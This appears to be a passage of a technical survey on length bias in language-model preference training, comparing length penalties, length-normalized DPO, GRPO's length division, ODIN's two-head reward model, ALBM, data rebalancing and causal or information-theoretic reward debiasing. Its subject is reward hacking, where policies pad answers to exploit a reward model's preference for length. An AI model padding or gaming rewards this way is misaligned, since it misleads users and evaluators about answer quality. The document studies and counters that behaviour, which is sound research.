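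Meng and colleagues nevertheless describe SimPO's length exploitation as minimal. Their main evidence is that its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. Their table shows an exception, the instruction-tuned Mistral model, where the raw rate is higher (34.8% against 32.1%). DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four setups. A length-controlled rate above the raw one mostly indicates that a model's answers are shorter than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Preview, whose answers are also fairly long.

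The margin may add to the growth because it keeps the loss pushing on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, as the rise from 0.35 to 0.60 in the worked example shows. In many datasets, the preferred answers in those pairs tend to be longer. The margin doesn't favor long answers directly, since it is the same for every pair. Meng and colleagues found that win rates first rose and then fell as they increased $\gamma$, but they don't give lengths for the different values. Their tuned margins don't track length. They used the largest, 1.6, for base Mistral, where length doubled, and the second largest, 1.4, for instruction-tuned Llama, where answers were shorter.

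*AMaPO* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It is a variant whose margin adapts to each pair and is zero when the policy already ranks the pair correctly. Removing that rule made answers significantly longer. The paper reports that, with the rule, answers were up to 203 tokens shorter than SimPO's and had a slightly higher raw win rate. The shorter Mistral answers from LMPO's probability-dependent margin support the same conclusion.

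### Length-normalized DPO

Developers can also keep the reference model and divide DPO's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ ($\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy to the SFT model) by length, which gives length-normalized DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

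*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts between the two scales by multiplying DPO's $\beta$ by the median answer length over the training pairs. With a median of 100 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.05 becomes 5.

That value, 5, has become a common default in openly published recipes. *Tulu 3* (2024), a documented recipe for turning Llama models into assistants, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO. Only length-normalized DPO beat the starting checkpoint overall, and only it was tuned further. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) followed the *Tulu 3* recommendation in a study of preference datasets, using $\beta = 5$ for seven of eight open models. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and $\beta$ for OLMo 2, another open model family, as does *Limite 1B* (2026) for a one-billion-parameter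 model. The *Limite 1B* report justifies the division with the mechanical argument that a summed reward gap partly reflects length. These recipes show that the loss is popular, but they don't measure how much shorter it makes answers.

The most careful measurement is an early one, by Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024). They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on a safety dataset and tested it on prompts from a different one, using a separate reward model to score the answers. They tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO, six for length-normalized DPO and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, each with the same range of learning rates and training times. The study took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

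| Best run of each method | DPO | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per answer | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| Mean score, relative to DPO | – | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| KL divergence from the SFT model, relative to DPO | – | −26.0% | −20.7% |

Answers became 16% and 23% shorter at about the same quality, and in direct comparisons the best SimPO run beat the best DPO run only 51% of the time. Dividing likelihood by length can therefore shorten answers relative to DPO even without a length penalty. The advantage shrank when Ahrabian and colleagues included less well-tuned runs. Among the best quarter of runs, length-normalized DPO produced more of the very longest answers than DPO. The study also capped answers at 256 tokens, so it couldn't detect growth beyond that length, and it didn't test R-DPO.

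Other results depend on the data. When Meng and colleagues added the division to DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% on the base Mistral model, almost as high as SimPO's, but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% on the instruction-tuned Mistral model. They attribute the difference to the preference data. Preferred answers were clearly longer than rejected ones in the base model's data but about the same length in the instruction-tuned model's, so there was little bias to remove. *FuseChat-3.0* (2025) found a small benefit on Llama 3.1 8B. The overall score was 42.6 before training, 46.2 after DPO and 47.3 after length-normalized DPO, with most of the difference in mathematics and coding. The paper attributes this to less verbosity, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

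*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results for length-normalized DPO on three models. On the older version of AlpacaEval, the method scored 0.4 to 1.6 points below plain DPO on all three. On AlpacaEval 2, its raw win rate was higher than its length-controlled win rate on two of them (30.6% against 28.5% on Llama 3.1 and 8.8% against 7.3% on an OLMo model). This gap is expected when answers are longer than the baseline's, so dividing by length probably left some length exploitation.

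A per-token penalty, as in R-DPO, shortens answers more directly than dividing by length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which introduced SamPO, reports average lengths of 372 tokens for DPO, 336 for SimPO and 250 for R-DPO, which it confusingly calls "length-normed DPO". It used preset values for all three, so this compares their typical effect on length, not their quality at equal length. Developers who want shorter answers may still need a separate length control. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference data in which many preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones. Adding length control at the DPO stage made answers substantially shorter and lowered benchmark scores, but the length-controlled model was better after the reinforcement learning that followed.

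### The same division in GRPO

Dividing by length can also make answers longer. GRPO gives each of the $G$ answers in a group an advantage $\hat A_i$, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving out the clipping that limits each update, training follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) showed that the factor $1/|y_i|$ biases training. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.005 in a 200-token answer but only −0.00125 in an 800-token answer. The factor has the same effect as replacing the advantage $\hat A_i$ with $\hat A_i/|y_i|$ in an undivided loss, so longer wrong answers are penalized less and shorter correct answers are rewarded more. Preference losses such as SimPO avoid this because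 they train on fixed pairs, and the policy can't reduce the penalty for a bad answer by writing a longer one.

The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant and also drops the division by the standard deviation. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its answers kept getting longer even when the reward was barely improving. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the reduction may not be due entirely to the change in length division.

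Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO objective doesn't contain it. In such code, training discourages an answer with a below-average reward less when the answer is long, so a per-token penalty has to overcome that incentive as well as the reward model's bias.

The size of the bias is uncertain. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a method wrote longer answers when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than when trained on correct ones alone, which supports the explanation. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is modest in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within a step, and stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that computes its ratios over whole answers. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems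 grew from 281 tokens early in GRPO training to 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also found that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones when training a small Qwen model with GRPO. But harder problems need more tokens and produce more errors, so some of that gap would exist anyway. The same paper describes DAPO's alternative, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token has equal weight. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the unbiased loss and found the same performance trends, so the bias may affect the length of answers more than their accuracy.

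## Reward models with a separate head for length

A length penalty is meant to offset a reward model's preference for length during reinforcement learning, without changing the reward model itself. *ODIN* aims to separate out that preference while the reward model is being trained. Its reward model has two outputs, one meant to track length and one meant to capture everything else. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second output. Chen and colleagues compared this method directly with a per-token penalty, so their results are directly relevant to whether a dedicated fix improves on the simplest control.

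### Two heads on the same features

An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long vector of features $f(x,y)$ and multiplies it by one row of weights to get a score. ODIN uses two rows, or heads, on the same features:

$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q\,f(x,y), \qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L\,f(x,y)$$

Here $r^Q$ is the quality reward and $r^L$ the length reward. Their sum has to explain the labellers' choices, through the usual ranking loss:

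$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w)+r^L(x,y_w)-r^Q(x,y_l)-r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss alone separates nothing. The sum equals $(W_Q+W_L)\,f(x,y)$, which is an ordinary reward with a single row of weights, and every way of splitting that row fits the labels equally well. A correlation loss picks out one kind of split:

$$\mathcal{L}_L(x,y) = \big|\rho\big(r^Q(x,y),|y|\big)\big| - \rho\big(r^L(x,y),|y|\big)$$

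where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length reward tracks length perfectly and the quality reward has no linear relation to it. Chen and colleagues apply it to preferred and rejected answers separately. Small batches give noisy correlations, so they compute it over the whole batch of 128 across all GPUs. The researchers behind *RRM* (2024), who trained their own ODIN reward model, used the same batch size for the same reason. Even with 128 answers, two unrelated quantities typically show a correlation of about 0.07 in one direction or the other.

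A further term, the orthogonality loss, pushes the two rows of weights towards being perpendicular, so that the heads read different directions in the feature space:

$$\mathcal{L}_O = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

There is a degenerate way to satisfy these extra losses. If $W_Q$ shrinks to zero, the quality reward is the same for every answer, so it has no relation to length and is trivially perpendicular to $W_L$. Chen and colleagues guard against this with weight normalization, which treats the direction and the size of a weight vector as separate parameters. The complete loss is

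$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}_L(x,y_w) + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}_L(x,y_l) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_O$$

They set both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ to 1 without much searching.

After the reward model is trained, the length head is discarded, and the policy maximizes $r^Q$ alone. Suppose a long answer scores 0.2 on quality and 0.9 on length, and a short one scores 0.5 and 0.1. The sums are 1.1 and 0.6, so the full model predicts that a labeller would choose the long answer 62% of the time. Without the length head, the short answer scores 0.3 higher.

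### In the ideal case, a fitted penalty

The correlation loss has a consequence that the paper does not draw out. If the length reward tracks length perfectly, it must be a straight line in the number of tokens, $r^L = a|y| + b$. Write $r$ for the sum of the two rewards, which the ranking loss trains as it would an ordinary reward model. Then

$$r^Q(x,y) = r(x,y) - a\,|y| - b$$

The constant $b$ does not affect the best policy, so $r^Q$ acts as an ordinary reward with a per-token penalty of $a$. Since $r^Q$ also has zero correlation with length, $a$ must equal the regression slope of reward on length, which is the fitted coefficient $\alpha^*$ from the length penalty discussion. At the minimum of its loss, ODIN is therefore a simple length penalty with a coefficient fitted on the preference data.

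Real training stops short of that minimum, and any benefit could come from this shortfall. An imperfect length head can absorb a curved relation between reward and length, or one that differs between kinds of prompt, and the shared features can change as both heads train. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Their quality reward lost both its linear and its rank correlation with length, while a penalty can remove only the linear correlation. But they do not report the rank correlation that remains after a penalty, or how closely the length head tracked length, so the explanation is untested.

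### What a correlation near zero leaves in place

Chen and colleagues measured the reward models on held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The labellers preferred the longer answer in 66% of these pairs. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it and this 66%, and does not appear in the paper.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN without orthogonality loss | ODIN |
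|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-length correlation | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy where the longer answer was preferred | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where the shorter answer was preferred | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Pairs in which the model scores the longer answer higher | 78% | 74% | 73% |

The correlation nearly disappeared, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. But the quality head still favored the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 66% for the labellers. When the labellers had chosen the shorter answer, the quality head favored the longer one more than half the time. Some of this preference may be justified, because longer answers were often better. But a quality head that ignored length and made some errors should have favored the longer answer less than 66% of the time, since errors pull the share towards 50%.

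Length and score can have zero correlation over a batch even when the reward model strongly prefers the longer answer within each pair, because the batch mixes answers to different prompts. The ranking loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss. In this invented example, the longer answer always scores 0.4 higher, yet the correlation across the four answers is zero.

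| Invented numbers | Shorter answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 100 tokens, reward 0.4 | 300 tokens, reward 0.8 |
| Prompt B | 300 tokens, reward 0.0 | 500 tokens, reward 0.4 |

A reward like this would pass the correlation test and still teach the policy to write longer answers. ReMax, one of the two algorithms in the study, subtracts the reward of the policy's greedy answer to the same prompt, so the constant cancels and only the 0.4 matters. It is unknown whether ODIN's quality head uses prompt constants in this way, but its accuracy on the two kinds of pair is a better guide to its length bias than the correlation of −0.03. A correlation computed among several answers to each prompt, as Singhal and colleagues did, would have answered this question.

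### The policies

The ordinary and ODIN reward models and the policies all started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2 on user-shared conversations. Chen and colleagues trained the reward models on 22,065 pairs from OpenAssistant and used 7,494 of its prompts for reinforcement learning. One PPO run took about 11 hours on eight GPUs, so the full grid of 324 settings would take roughly 28,500 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues did not finish every run with the lowest $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with Vicuna's on the 300 LIMA prompts, under the Pareto-front protocol.

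Tuning the ordinary setup helped, but did not produce a clear recipe. A tighter limit on PPO's updates raised the front by about 2.5 points. A larger $\beta$ kept answers short but lowered the Win Score. Clipping large rewards helped at some thresholds, but a tight threshold hindered learning with ReMax.

ODIN's Pareto front lay above the ordinary reward model's at every length from about 210 tokens up, with both PPO and ReMax, even though the ordinary model's front came from a larger search that included runs with a length penalty. *ODIN* plots the fronts but doesn't state the gap between them, so the claim that the improvement is significant rests on how the curves look.

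A narrower comparison isolates the length penalty by using the same reinforcement learning settings for runs with the ordinary reward, the penalty and ODIN. The penalty raised the front for both algorithms, and ODIN raised it further. The curves span roughly 210 to 260 tokens for ReMax but only about 185 to 220 for PPO, so only about ten tokens of the PPO range lie above 210, the range that Chen and colleagues trust.

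### How well they tuned the penalty

Of the tests of a fair comparison set out earlier, ODIN clearly passes the one that asks for a simple control, and it does well on equal length. The weak point is the search over the penalty's coefficient. Chen and colleagues tried these values of $\alpha$:

- ReMax: 0.000001, 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001
- PPO: 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001

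They ran fewer experiments with the penalty than without it, because of limited compute. The three smallest ReMax values in the grid are also close to no penalty, since 100 extra tokens lower the reward by at most 0.001. They do not say which $\alpha$ gave the best front. If it was 0.001, which is at the edge of the grid, a stronger penalty might have done better.

There is some reason to suspect this. The fitted slope is $\rho\,\sigma_r/\sigma_L$, and the ordinary reward model's $\rho$ was 0.451. The paper does not report the standard deviations of reward and length, but clipping ReMax's rewards at 1 hindered learning, which suggests that rewards often differ by about that much. If the standard deviation of the reward was 1 and that of length 150 tokens, the slope was about 0.003, three times the largest penalty in the grid. With the same spread in length, the reward's standard deviation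 would have to be about 0.33 for the slope to match that largest penalty, 0.001. These spreads are guesses, and the slope among a policy's answers to one prompt may differ from the slope on a dataset.

But the possibility matters because ODIN would fit its own coefficient to the data. Its lead over the penalty could therefore come partly from removing more of the length reward than any run in the penalty grid did. Extending the grid to 0.003 and 0.01 would have shown whether this was so, but the conference version of the paper has the same grid as the preprint. Later papers have used 0.001 as a fixed penalty baseline, including *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025).

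A pair of answers in *ODIN* shows the kind of padding that a penalty of this size can leave. Asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy corrects the sum in 18 tokens. The PPO policy trained with a length penalty makes the same correction, repeats it, and offers further help, using 69 tokens. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the extra 51 tokens lower the reward by 0.051.

### Human judges at matched lengths

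Chen and colleagues also selected the best ODIN and baseline policies at similar lengths and had GPT-4 and human raters compare them. The baseline policies had been trained with a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues consider this a limitation because it leaves no direct comparison with a policy that had no length control. However, a baseline with a length penalty is more useful for judging what ODIN adds beyond a simple control.

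The conference version labels the groups 230, 245 and 260 tokens for ReMax, and 230 and 240 for PPO. The *ODIN* preprint describes these lengths as close to those of the reference models Vicuna (220), GPT-3.5 Turbo (238) and tulu-2-dpo-7b (265), an open model trained with DPO. The matching is approximate, to within perhaps ten tokens.

Student raters saw 60 LIMA prompts in each group and could choose either answer or a tie. They preferred the ODIN policy in every group, by the widest margin at the greatest length. The paper again shows the shares of wins, ties and losses as bars without numerical values. With 60 prompts per group, the uncertainty is large. If ODIN won half the comparisons and lost 30%, its Win Score would be 70, with a standard error of about 11 points. The stated rating counts also do not match. Eight students rating 90 samples each make 720 ratings, but three ratings for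 each sample in five groups of 60 make 900.

The agreement across all the groups is stronger evidence than any single group's result, although the groups share raters and prompts. But ODIN's lead was smaller in the shorter groups, where the length penalty was more likely to be effective. A penalized policy that still averages 260 tokens, 40 more than Vicuna, probably had a weak penalty. This pattern suggests that ODIN doesn't have a large advantage over an effective penalty, which is the comparison that matters most.

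The methods scored almost the same on benchmarks with checkable answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the ODIN policies scored 34.6–34.7% and the ordinary ones 33.7–33.9%, against 32.7% for Vicuna. ODIN's lead over the ordinary policies is six to eight questions out of 817. On three other tests of knowledge and reasoning, all scores were within 0.9 points of one another at a given length. The paper concludes that ODIN does better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary policy scored higher on two of the four tests. These baselines used the ordinary reward model, so even the small gain on TruthfulQA is not evidence that ODIN does better than a length penalty.

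### A second test, and a length reward that depends on the prompt

As a baseline for their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) retrained ODIN in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* on the 19,600 WebGPT comparisons, again starting from Vicuna-7B. ALBM is based on the objection that ODIN discards the length reward for every request, although someone who asks for a thorough explanation may want a longer answer than someone who asks a narrow factual question.

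ALBM keeps ODIN's two heads, its correlation loss and its orthogonality loss. It adds a third head that reads only the prompt and outputs a weight $w(x)$ for the length reward:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

The ranking loss applies to this combined reward, and separate ranking losses train the quality head and the length head. Reinforcement learning then uses the combined reward. In the earlier example, the long answer scored 0.2 on quality and 0.9 on length, and the short one scored 0.5 and 0.1, so the long answer wins whenever $w(x)$ exceeds 0.375. Prompts that call for detail should get a higher weight than quick questions. If the length head were exactly linear in length, ALBM would amount to the quality reward plus a per-token reward that varies by prompt.

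The table compares these reward models with an ordinary one and with one that Bu and colleagues trained on data balanced so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. The last two columns describe the PPO policies. GPT-4o judged each policy's answers against those of the ordinary reward model's policy.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Reward-length correlation | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Mean tokens | Win / tie / loss |
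|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 80.6% | 35.8% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 55.7% | 62.8% | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 54.9% | 61.0% | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 69.5% | 53.5% | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 |

Removing length lowered ODIN's accuracy by 4.3 points here, compared with 0.9 on OpenAssistant. This fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that reward models trained on WebGPT learn little besides length. This version of the quality head also had a much weaker preference for the longer answer in a pair. If labellers preferred the longer answer in about 60% of these pairs, which roughly fits the reported accuracies, the ordinary model favored the longer answer in 74% of pairs, ODIN in 49% and ALBM in 60%. So two ODIN reward models with nearly the same correlation with length behaved quite differently when comparing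 pairs.

ODIN's policy performed about as well as the ordinary one, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the two tests used different data and protocols, because Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same training step rather than at the same length. ODIN's answers were 21% shorter, and a judge that favors length would score them lower for it. They were only 8 tokens longer than the SFT model's answers, which averaged 198 tokens and lost to the ordinary policy's 50% to 16%. ODIN therefore kept most of PPO's gain while dropping nearly all of the added length. This is a good result, but reward scaling, a much simpler control, did something similar on the same dataset in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

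ALBM's policy won more often than it lost, with answers 33 tokens shorter than the ordinary policy's. These results do not show what the third head contributes, because ALBM's answers were 22 tokens longer than ODIN's, GPT-4o never compared the two directly, and each was run only once, with the same $\beta$ of 0.007. Bu and colleagues did not test a length penalty. They dismiss controls applied during PPO because earlier experiments found that these often weaken training, but Chen and colleagues' penalty results do not support that reading.

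Their claim that ALBM adapts to the prompt has better support. They took questions from several Reddit communities, including cooking and legal advice, and edited the answers in each pair. In one version they lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the rejected one, and in another they did the reverse. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much length sways the reward model within a pair, which a correlation pooled over prompts cannot measure. Length swayed the ordinary model strongly in every community and ODIN weakly. ALBM generally relied more on length in communities where length correlated more strongly with human ratings.

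Bu and colleagues also report accuracy separately for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data, but these labels are misleading. They sort pairs by outcome, so a pair counts as length-sensitive if the longer answer won, whatever the question. The columns above use plainer names for the same split. The accuracy gain on WebGPT also transfers only in part:

| Accuracy | Ordinary | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|
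| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Tested on Anthropic's dialogues | 63.4% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Tested on Stack | 60.7% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B as the base model | 64.5% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B as the base model | 63.3% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

ALBM beat ODIN every time but did worse than the ordinary reward model in three of the four further tests. ODIN's correlation with length also reappeared on unfamiliar data, at 0.23 on the dialogues, and it was 0.23 with Vicuna-13B as the base model. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues did not see length exploitation with every model and dataset, so this kind of fix may be unnecessary in some setups.

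### Verbosity as one score among several

A related design gives the reward model more than two outputs. Annotators rate each answer on several scales, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and the reward model learns to predict every rating. Developers then combine the predictions with fixed weights, and give verbosity a negative one:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y), \qquad w_{\text{verbosity}} < 0$$

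Here $s_k$ is the predicted rating on scale $k$. Unlike ODIN's length head, the verbosity score is trained on human ratings, so it can in principle distinguish a long answer that needs its length from a padded one.

A verbosity head improves on a flat length penalty only if it penalizes useful tokens less than padding. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of −0.4, and 100 more tokens raise the verbosity rating by 0.5, which lowers the reward by 0.2. If the tokens are useful and raise the helpfulness rating by 0.5, the reward rises by 0.3 overall. If they are padding and raise the helpfulness rating by only 0.1, the reward falls by 0.1. Both results are right, but subtracting 0.002 per token from the helpfulness score would give exactly the same rewards.

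A fair comparison between a verbosity head and a per-token penalty would keep the other weights fixed, set the verbosity weight to zero, and tune the penalty until the answers matched the length of those produced with the verbosity weight. The weights need to be checked as carefully as $\alpha$, because the other scales can also favor longer answers, which annotators may rate as more helpful. The negative verbosity weight has to offset that preference too, and the size needed depends on the data and the reward model.

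## Reward models trained or corrected to ignore length

ODIN splits a reward model's score in two and discards the length part. Other methods keep a single score and try to make it independent of length, either by changing how the reward model is trained or by adjusting its scores afterwards. Their main claimed advantage over a per-token penalty is that they can remove nonlinear relations between length and reward. How much weight this claim deserves depends on how strong a penalty their developers tested them against.

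### Rebalancing the preference pairs

The simplest correction changes the training data, not the loss. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in 10-token bins. They then randomly dropped pairs until, for each size of difference, the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. If 300 pairs have a preferred answer about 20 tokens longer and 200 have one about 20 tokens shorter, they keep 200 of each. Always picking the longer answer then does no better than chance. Given how often the longer answer won in each dataset, this method keeps at most about 89% of the WebGPT pairs, 81% of Stack and 74% of RLCD.

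Where a cell has two figures, the ordinary reward model comes first and the rebalanced one second.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 61.5%, 52.6% | 70%, 61.9% | 80%, 73.1% |
| Reward-length correlation | 0.72, −0.13 | 0.55, −0.09 | 0.67, 0.62 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230, – | 257, 148 | 94, 82 |
| Share won against standard PPO | – | 57% | 44% |

On Stack, rebalancing worked better than any change to PPO that Singhal and colleagues tried. The policy's answers were 55 tokens shorter than the SFT model's, yet they won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO's answers, even though the judge may favor longer ones. Training with the length penalty had failed to converge on this dataset.

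On WebGPT, the rebalanced model's accuracy was close to chance, which fits the earlier sign that the ordinary model had learned little there besides length. Singhal and colleagues report no policy results for the rebalanced model. When Bu and colleagues rebalanced the same dataset, their policy wrote short answers and lost to the ordinary policy more often than it won.

On RLCD, rebalancing hardly changed the correlation. One possible reason is that rebalancing breaks the link between length and the labels, but not between length and other features. If the reward model learns to score detail highly, and the more detailed answers to a prompt are also longer, its scores will still rise with length. The policy trained after rebalancing averaged 82 tokens and won 44% of comparisons. With the length penalty on the same dataset, the policy averaged 72 tokens and also won 44%, so the simpler method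 did at least as well.

Singhal and colleagues also added training pairs in which a rejected answer to the prompt beats a preferred answer to a different prompt. These pairs teach the reward model to check whether an answer fits its prompt, and don't target length directly. They lowered the correlation between reward and length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets without reducing accuracy. On WebGPT, the policy's answers shrank to 139 tokens and won 49% of comparisons, about what reward scaling had achieved. On RLCD, they grew to 112 tokens even though the correlation had fallen from 0.67 to 0.43, so a lower correlation in the reward model doesn't guarantee shorter answers from the policy.

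### Causal rewards

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter definition of an unbiased score. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if an answer would get the same score had its length been different and everything not caused by length stayed the same. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody can see what a 100-token answer would have been at 50 tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore require the score to be statistically independent of length, a condition that invariance implies.

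To impose it, they divide answers into $M$ bins by length and add a term to the ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r),\,p_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $p_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two distributions are by the largest gap between their averages of any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. With a suitable class, it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The unconditional version applies the term to all answers together, and the conditional version applies it to preferred and rejected answers separately.

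A fitted length penalty makes the straight-line slope of reward against length zero. The MMD term requires the average, spread and shape of the scores to match across lengths. It would remove both curved relations in the earlier invented example, which a penalty left in place. It also acts while the reward model trains, so the model can change which features it uses, whereas a penalty only adjusts the finished score.

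The stricter condition has drawbacks. If longer answers in the data really are better on average, matching the distributions erases that difference too. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* raises the related objection that the constraint may flatten scores for groups of answers that ought to differ. Comparisons between bins are also noisy, because a batch of 128 pairs has only 256 answers, or about 13 per bin with 20 bins.

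Wang and colleagues also note that independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. In an invented example, half the prompts pair a 100-token answer with a 300-token one. The shorter answer's score $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the longer one scores $(1+u)/2$. The other prompts pair a 300-token answer with a 500-token one. There the longer answer's score $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the shorter one scores $u/2$. Scores at each of the three lengths are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the MMD term is zero, yet the longer answer scores higher in every pair. A trained model is unlikely to produce scores this neatly arranged, but a low MMD doesn't rule out a preference for length among answers to the same prompt.

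Wang and colleagues tested the method on length with Llama 3 8B and the Alpaca preference data, using PPO and the Pareto-front protocol from *ODIN*. Their control was better than most because the ordinary reward model got nearly as many runs as the conditional causal model. The ordinary model got 56 runs, covering four KL coefficients, two learning rates and seven length penalties. The conditional causal model got 60, covering the same KL coefficients, three numbers of bins and five values of $\lambda$. Both causal versions had a higher front and a higher smoothed average than the ordinary reward model with its length penalty. The paper shows these results only in plots, without numbers for the size of the gap.

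The penalty per token was 0, 0.000001, 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. In 32 of the 56 runs, 100 extra tokens therefore lowered the reward by at most 0.001, which is practically no penalty. Only eight runs used the strongest value, where *ODIN*'s search also stopped, so the best penalty may again lie above the tested range. Searching over the KL coefficient doesn't make up for this, since lowering it magnifies the bias and the penalty equally. The causal runs, by contrast, varied $\lambda$ a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 100.

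In a separate test, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each prompt and ranked them with reward models trained with different values of $\lambda$. Shorter answers moved up the ranking as $\lambda$ increased, which shows that $\lambda$ controls the bias. Like $\alpha$, it therefore needs tuning, and too high a value could favor answers just because they are short.

### Removing length from the features

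DIR, short for "debiasing via information optimization for reward models", was introduced in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, largely the work of a team at Alibaba. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. Unlike a correlation, it registers any kind of relation and is zero only if the two are independent. Training tries to

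$$\max_\phi\; I(\text{preference};\,x,y,\bar y) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\,b)$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two answers to prompt $x$, "preference" is the reward model's prediction of which one wins, and $b$ records whether the preferred answer is the longer one. Neither quantity can be computed exactly. Minimizing the ordinary ranking loss raises a lower bound on the first, so that part of training stays as it was. For the second, each step of training works as follows:

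1. The reward model turns both answers into feature vectors, and DIR subtracts the rejected answer's vector from the preferred one's to get $\Delta h$.
2. A small classifier $q$ learns to predict $b$ from $\Delta h$.
3. The reward model then updates to reduce the ranking loss and, at the same time, an estimate of what $\Delta h$ gives away about $b$:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big]$$

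The expression compares how well the classifier's prediction for a pair fits that pair's own label with how well it fits the labels of all $B$ pairs in the batch. Suppose the longer answer wins in half the pairs. If the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the estimate is about 1.1. If it always gives it 0.5, the estimate is zero. The reward score depends only on the features, so if the features contain no information about $b$, neither does the score.

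The paper's loss term puts a minus sign in front of this expression, and the total loss adds that term. Minimizing the total would therefore increase the information about length, so anyone implementing the formula should drop the minus sign.

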